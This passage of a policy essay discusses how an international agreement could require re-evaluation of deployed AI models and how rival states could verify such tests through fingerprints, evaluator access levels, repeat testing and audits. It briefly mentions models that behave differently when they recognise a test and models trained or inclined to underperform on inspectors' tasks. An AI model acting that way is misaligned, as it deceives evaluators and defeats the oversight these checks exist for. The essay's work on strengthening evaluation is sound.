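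If the firm's country has not joined, the technical body can still test the version once the firm publishes it, but a bad result can lead only to warnings and the removal of public copies. If the firm keeps the version private, the clause achieves nothing unless someone discovers what the firm has done. MIRI's draft would require inspectors to approve fine-tuning above 10^22 FLOP, but it would not cover smaller runs, and it could not bind a firm in a country outside the agreement either.

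*A model below the compute threshold runs with very large inference compute.* Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, are of the relevant size. Scher and colleagues put their training compute at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. Suppose a model like these solves 20% of the hacking tasks with a normal token budget and 48% with 50 million tokens per task. Its training compute never brings it under the agreement, so it is covered only if the technical body finds out about the higher capability and lists the model.

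The body would have to test the strongest models below the threshold without waiting for a complaint. This should be affordable. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would take 50 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. An expert team to build good scaffolds would cost much more. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover both named models automatically, but it would also add many models that need no attention. Users could also still run models just below the new threshold for longer.

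### Would developers face unpredictable duties?

A company could plan its releases carefully and still have to test a model because of something published by someone outside the company. It might then have to restrict a function its customers depend on. A compute threshold avoids this uncertainty, since the developer knows before training whether the rule applies.

The clause makes the burden of a notice fairly predictable, even though its date isn't. Most notices would lead only to a short test, and developers would know the tasks and the warning level in advance. The technical body could also collect less urgent methods and send them out together every month. Because of the way capabilities grow, developers would still sometimes have to act unexpectedly or else leave a function available after learning that it has become dangerous.

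Competitors might also abuse the trigger by building a scaffold to get a rival's model restricted. Testing each method on several models would help, because a good general scaffold would affect the competitor's own products too. If a scaffold works only on the rival's model and makes that model dangerous, the builder's motive shouldn't matter.

### Would the stock of old models become too large to test?

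If ten developers each release four covered models a year, there will be 120 models after three years. Re-evaluating each one fully twice a year would mean 240 re-evaluations annually. If each takes one team a month, the world would need 20 full-time teams.

Under paragraph 7, most models would need only two scheduled re-evaluations before leaving the schedule. Forty new models a year would then require about 80 re-evaluations, which would take roughly seven teams. More would be needed if many models stayed near the warning level, but those models deserve the effort. Old models would still need short tests after a notice, and a developer could run many of these tests automatically.

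Models whose developers have closed down would still accumulate, and most would be open-weight. The technical body would have to choose which of them to test, probably starting with the most downloaded.

### Would developers avoid looking for new capabilities?

Under the elicitation trigger, a developer that finds a powerful new scaffold creates work for itself and may have to restrict its product. It could respond by doing less elicitation research or not recording what it finds.

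The scheduled test limits how much a developer gains by not knowing about new capabilities, since it has to test the model again within six months anyway. The duty also applies to advances that reasonable monitoring would have revealed. Penalties could strengthen this effect if developers paid nothing for gains they reported themselves but a large fine for obvious gains that they missed and outsiders found.

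Employees could also help by reporting violations. MIRI's draft would require states to prohibit retaliation against people who do so in good faith, cancel confidentiality agreements that would prevent them from reporting, and offer them asylum. An agreement limited to re-evaluation might not need the asylum provision, but without some protection, an engineer who knows about an unreported result has good reason to keep quiet. None of this forces a company to do creative work on elicitation, so the technical body and independent researchers would have to do some of it themselves.

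### Would states delegate the decision?

Governments' reluctance seems to be the most serious obstacle. VOA reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also argued that American laboratories need to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't yet exist.

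A re-evaluation clause would require much less than MIRI's draft. The technical body could require a test and circulate a warning, but each government would still decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and how to restrict its own companies. Governments would probably exclude military models and secret assets, such as undisclosed software flaws, so the clause would not cover what a state can do with them.

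How states can block a notice matters more than who sends it. In MIRI's draft, one veto is enough to end an emergency change. A notice requiring a test should instead remain in force unless the council agrees to cancel it, because wrongly blocking a notice could leave a dangerous model in use, which is worse than wasting a few weeks on an unnecessary test. The United States and China may reject this because neither could then cancel a notice alone. A compromise would let a government refuse a particular test but require it to give the other parties written reasons within a set period, much as the Cartagena Protocol requires when an exporting country asks for a review.

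States could also begin without a treaty. MIRI's staged plan includes annual confidential exchanges between the United States and China about the capabilities of their most consequential systems. Capability could grow a lot in a year, so it would be better to start with exchanges every six months. The two governments could extend their planned exchange on testing to models already in use, and use the incident channel to warn each other when a new scaffold makes many models more dangerous. Neither step would require them to share model weights or accept an outside body's decisions.

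## How could other states check that a model was re-evaluated?

Other states can already test publicly available models, but they can't yet confirm what a rival state's developer tested in private, how hard its testers tried, or which models it keeps for its own staff.

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with training and other very large computing jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only rules on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Work on that scale needs a data centre, a large power supply and many employees, all of which are hard to hide. Even so, the mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, were still at the research stage in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance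 of AI Compute* (2026).

Enhancements are much easier to hide. One person can write a scaffold on a laptop, and a better prompt may be a single sentence that leaves no trace. Either can run on chips that also serve ordinary customers.

A re-evaluation duty is in one way easier to verify than a limit on weapons. Arms inspectors often have to show that a state has not done something, such as keep a secret stockpile. Under a clause like the one proposed earlier, a state has to show that its developer re-evaluated the model, so an honest developer has a reason to produce the evidence. Inspectors have to check that the tested model is the one in use, that the testers elicited its abilities adequately, and that the reported result is true, but they don't have to find every scaffold in the world.

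### Is the tested model the one in use?

The simplest tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single parameter of a model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint. A developer could enter the fingerprint of each released version in a shared register. Testers would compute the fingerprint of their own copy, and a match would show that the files are identical. The mathematics is well established, but no international register of model versions seems to exist.

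Anyone can make this comparison for an open-weight model. For a hosted model, a match doesn't show which file answers customers' requests. The developer may also have changed the model since the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation before release that evaluators test a different version from the one customers get.

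The weights are only part of what customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, describes "configuration drift", in which a company keeps the same weights but enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users to a different model. A useful register would therefore record the tools, filters and token limits as well as the fingerprint of the weights.

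Outside testers could check a hosted model by sending the same prompts many times to the tested copy and to the public service, then comparing the statistical patterns in the answers. Brundage and colleagues expected auditors to be able to use such patterns by mid-2026 if companies invested in the necessary methods and protections. A dishonest company could recognise the testers' account and send its requests to the approved model, so the testers would need accounts that look like those of ordinary users.

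Hardware could provide stronger evidence. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can sign a statement about which program and model it is running. Google and Nvidia already sell the components, but *Beyond Training* found that none of the four large providers it studied offered such a statement through its ordinary model interface. It estimated that offering one would take two to three years. A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, but this still requires far too much extra computation for the largest models.

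*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. This could help confirm that a data centre ran the work its owner declared. The method doesn't address whether that work complied with a rule, so even a perfect record would show only that a test took place, not whether the test was any good.

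### Did the testers try hard enough?

An outsider needs good access to a model to check that it was re-evaluated. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what information they receive about it, and how much time they have. The second includes information about safeguards, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request. They combine these aspects into three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level below.

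| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, and versions without refusals or filters | Outline of training data, tools, safeguards and internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens | Test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
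| AL3 | The model's internal activity, and full control over how to fine-tune it | Full test reports, scaffold design and details of training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today. It seems a sensible minimum for a scheduled re-evaluation, because it allows fine-tuning, which can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Evaluators don't see how the developer's scaffold is designed below AL3, but they can use a better scaffold of their own.

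In practice, access has been much more limited. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, outsiders had not tried AL3's full internal access on a closed model. It should be easier to give evaluators more time for a re-evaluation, because the model is already on the market and there is no launch to delay.

Other states could partly check a re-evaluation through reports of its inference compute, which would show if testers used far fewer tokens per task than attackers can afford. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request, according to *Beyond Training*, so outside evaluators who use these services would have a record. But a large token count doesn't prove that the scaffold was good, and a company or state that runs its own servers can report a false count.

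Electrical measurements might eventually expose a false number reported for a re-evaluation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, inference and other work, including training hidden within work declared as serving customers. A similar method might show whether a data centre had run a long test, but it would reveal little about the quality of the prompts.

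Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are harder to evaluate. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Examining the model's internal activity may help, but requires the deepest access.

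Rival states may also suspect that a developer deliberately trained its model to fail the inspectors' tasks. Inspectors could keep the tasks secret and make them look like ordinary work. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. Neither precaution can prove that the results reflect the model's full capabilities.

### Is the reported result true?

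A company's own report gives a rival state only weak evidence that a model was re-evaluated. *Beyond Training* found that the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI produce reports without a cryptographic signature. A signature would show who issued a report and that nobody had changed it since, but the company could still sign a false result.

Repeating the test is better. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 38% of a set of hacking tasks, but the true figure is 52%, above the 45% warning level used earlier. If a public institute repeats n randomly chosen tasks, the typical error from chance is:

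√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 25 tasks, the typical error in the share of tasks that the model solves is about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 14 points is weak evidence of a real difference. The error falls to about 5 points with 100 tasks, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

A gap could also arise because the institute built a better scaffold, so the institute needs to run two tests. It can check the developer's honesty by using the developer's scaffold, prompts and token budget, then check the elicitation by using its own best methods.

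Public institutes have some experience testing together. Their network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

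In February 2025 the network published a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise tested agents in July 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

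These exercises aimed to improve shared methods, not to check whether a developer reported its results honestly. They also show how honest testers can disagree. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up the work on agents with a joint evaluation of data leaks during routine use. They note that automated and human graders may reach different conclusions because people have different opinions about a task and its context. Rival states could mistake such a disagreement for cheating.

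Common evaluation methods would reduce the problem. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that members of the NAAIMES network reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025. The network has since issued a guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A re-evaluation agreement could require testers to follow such a guide and record any departure from it.

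Independent audits go further than repeat tests because auditors can also examine records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit provides. The dates and costs are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors do | When it could be ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system through its interface, usually for a few weeks | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
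| AAL-2 | Repeat some internal tests, interview staff and check that the tested model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company's models and computing over several years | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Search for deliberate deception, using tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

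At AAL-1, auditors largely trust the company's statements and can miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. AAL-2 could catch a company that reports only its favourable results, but a determined fraud might still succeed. Only AAL-4 would provide what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation, and they considered it infeasible when they wrote. Their dates for the top two levels assumed that major investment would begin soon.

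They also want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. That would suit a re-evaluation duty well, because another state could see that a finding had expired without seeing the confidential evidence behind it.

### Secrets and dangerous results

Deep access to a model can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who see a model's token probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. A hostile inspector could also use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack.

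Partners can manage much of this with confidentiality agreements, testing on the company's premises and temporary accounts. Secure enclaves could protect both the evaluator's tasks and the company's model. According to Brundage and colleagues, the non-profit OpenMined has tried such enclaves with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

A government won't show a rival state secrets such as its file of undisclosed software flaws, so other states can't verify how much that file improved a model. Negotiators should not write an agreement as if other states could.

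Some results are dangerous to share, because a full transcript may name specific pathogens, describe an effective scaffold or reveal a weakness in a safeguard. The developer could tell other states only whether the model reached the warning level, and publish a fingerprint of the complete report. If a dispute arose, cleared experts could read the report and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint would also prove that the report existed by a certain date, which matters when a developer has 14 days to run a short test, though it would not prove that the contents were true.

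### The cost of checking

In the earlier example, ten developers released 40 covered models a year, which required about 80 full re-evaluations annually. Independently checking every one at AAL-1 would cost $24 million to $48 million a year and occupy many skilled evaluators.

Checking one report in five at random would reduce the bill to between $4.8 million and $9.6 million. If the network's ten members shared the work, each would do fewer than two checks a year. If a company falsified two reports every year, the chance that inspectors would check at least one of them would be 36% (1 − 0.8²) in a single year and about 74% over three years. This may deter a company that would lose customers if inspectors caught it. These odds are less reassuring if one false report could hide a model that helps people build biological weapons, so inspectors should always check models close to the warning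 level.

### Models that only employees use

All of these methods work only if other states know the model exists. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why other states may not know about a model that a company uses only internally. A public model attracts user reports, press coverage and outside researchers, but an internal one may produce no sign that a regulator can see. It may also be more dangerous, because companies often remove refusals from internal versions and let them change code or start training runs.

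Existing laws help only a little. California's SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk, but not the test data behind them. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register, though registration doesn't reveal which models they use internally. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

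Internal models also change without being released. A company may fine-tune one every day and connect it to new tools, so a duty to test before release may never apply. A fixed testing date would work better, if inspectors knew about the model.

An audit of the whole company could search for undisclosed models. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the company's total computing capacity with its declared uses, since a large gap could indicate such a model. This method is much less useful for a small internal model with a powerful scaffold, because its computing use could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary jobs.

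Employees may be the best source in that case. Baker and colleagues list six methods of verification: whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence, security features in chips, devices that monitor data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The first three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a state may punish anyone who talks.

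### What could rivals verify today?

Verification between rival states has to withstand deception by a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. *Beyond Training* rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found none adequate against a state that runs its own servers. One author assigned the ratings. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, giving the same rating for five and a slightly more cautious one for the other two.

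Rival states can still check quite a lot about public models, because they can run their own tests without trusting the developer. The table lists this separately from what partners could check with the developer's cooperation.

| Claim | Between rivals today | Only between partners today | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Yes for a published open-weight file | Hosted models, with statistical signatures and access to records | Proof of what a rival's servers are running |
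| The elicitation was adequate | Partly, by testing public models with better methods | Hosted models without safeguards, using fine-tuning and the developer's test records | Proof that a model did not hold back |
| The reported result is true | Roughly, if the model is public and the developer shares its tasks and methods | Confidential results, by repeating a sample | Results for a rival's secret or internal models |

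Open-weight models are the best place for rivals to start. The United States and China could each test the other's strongest open-weight models and compare results without admitting inspectors to their laboratories. Checks on hosted models would be less dependable because a government can cut off foreign users, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An agreement could require each side to keep an account open for the other's public institute and treat an unexplained loss of access as a failure to show compliance.
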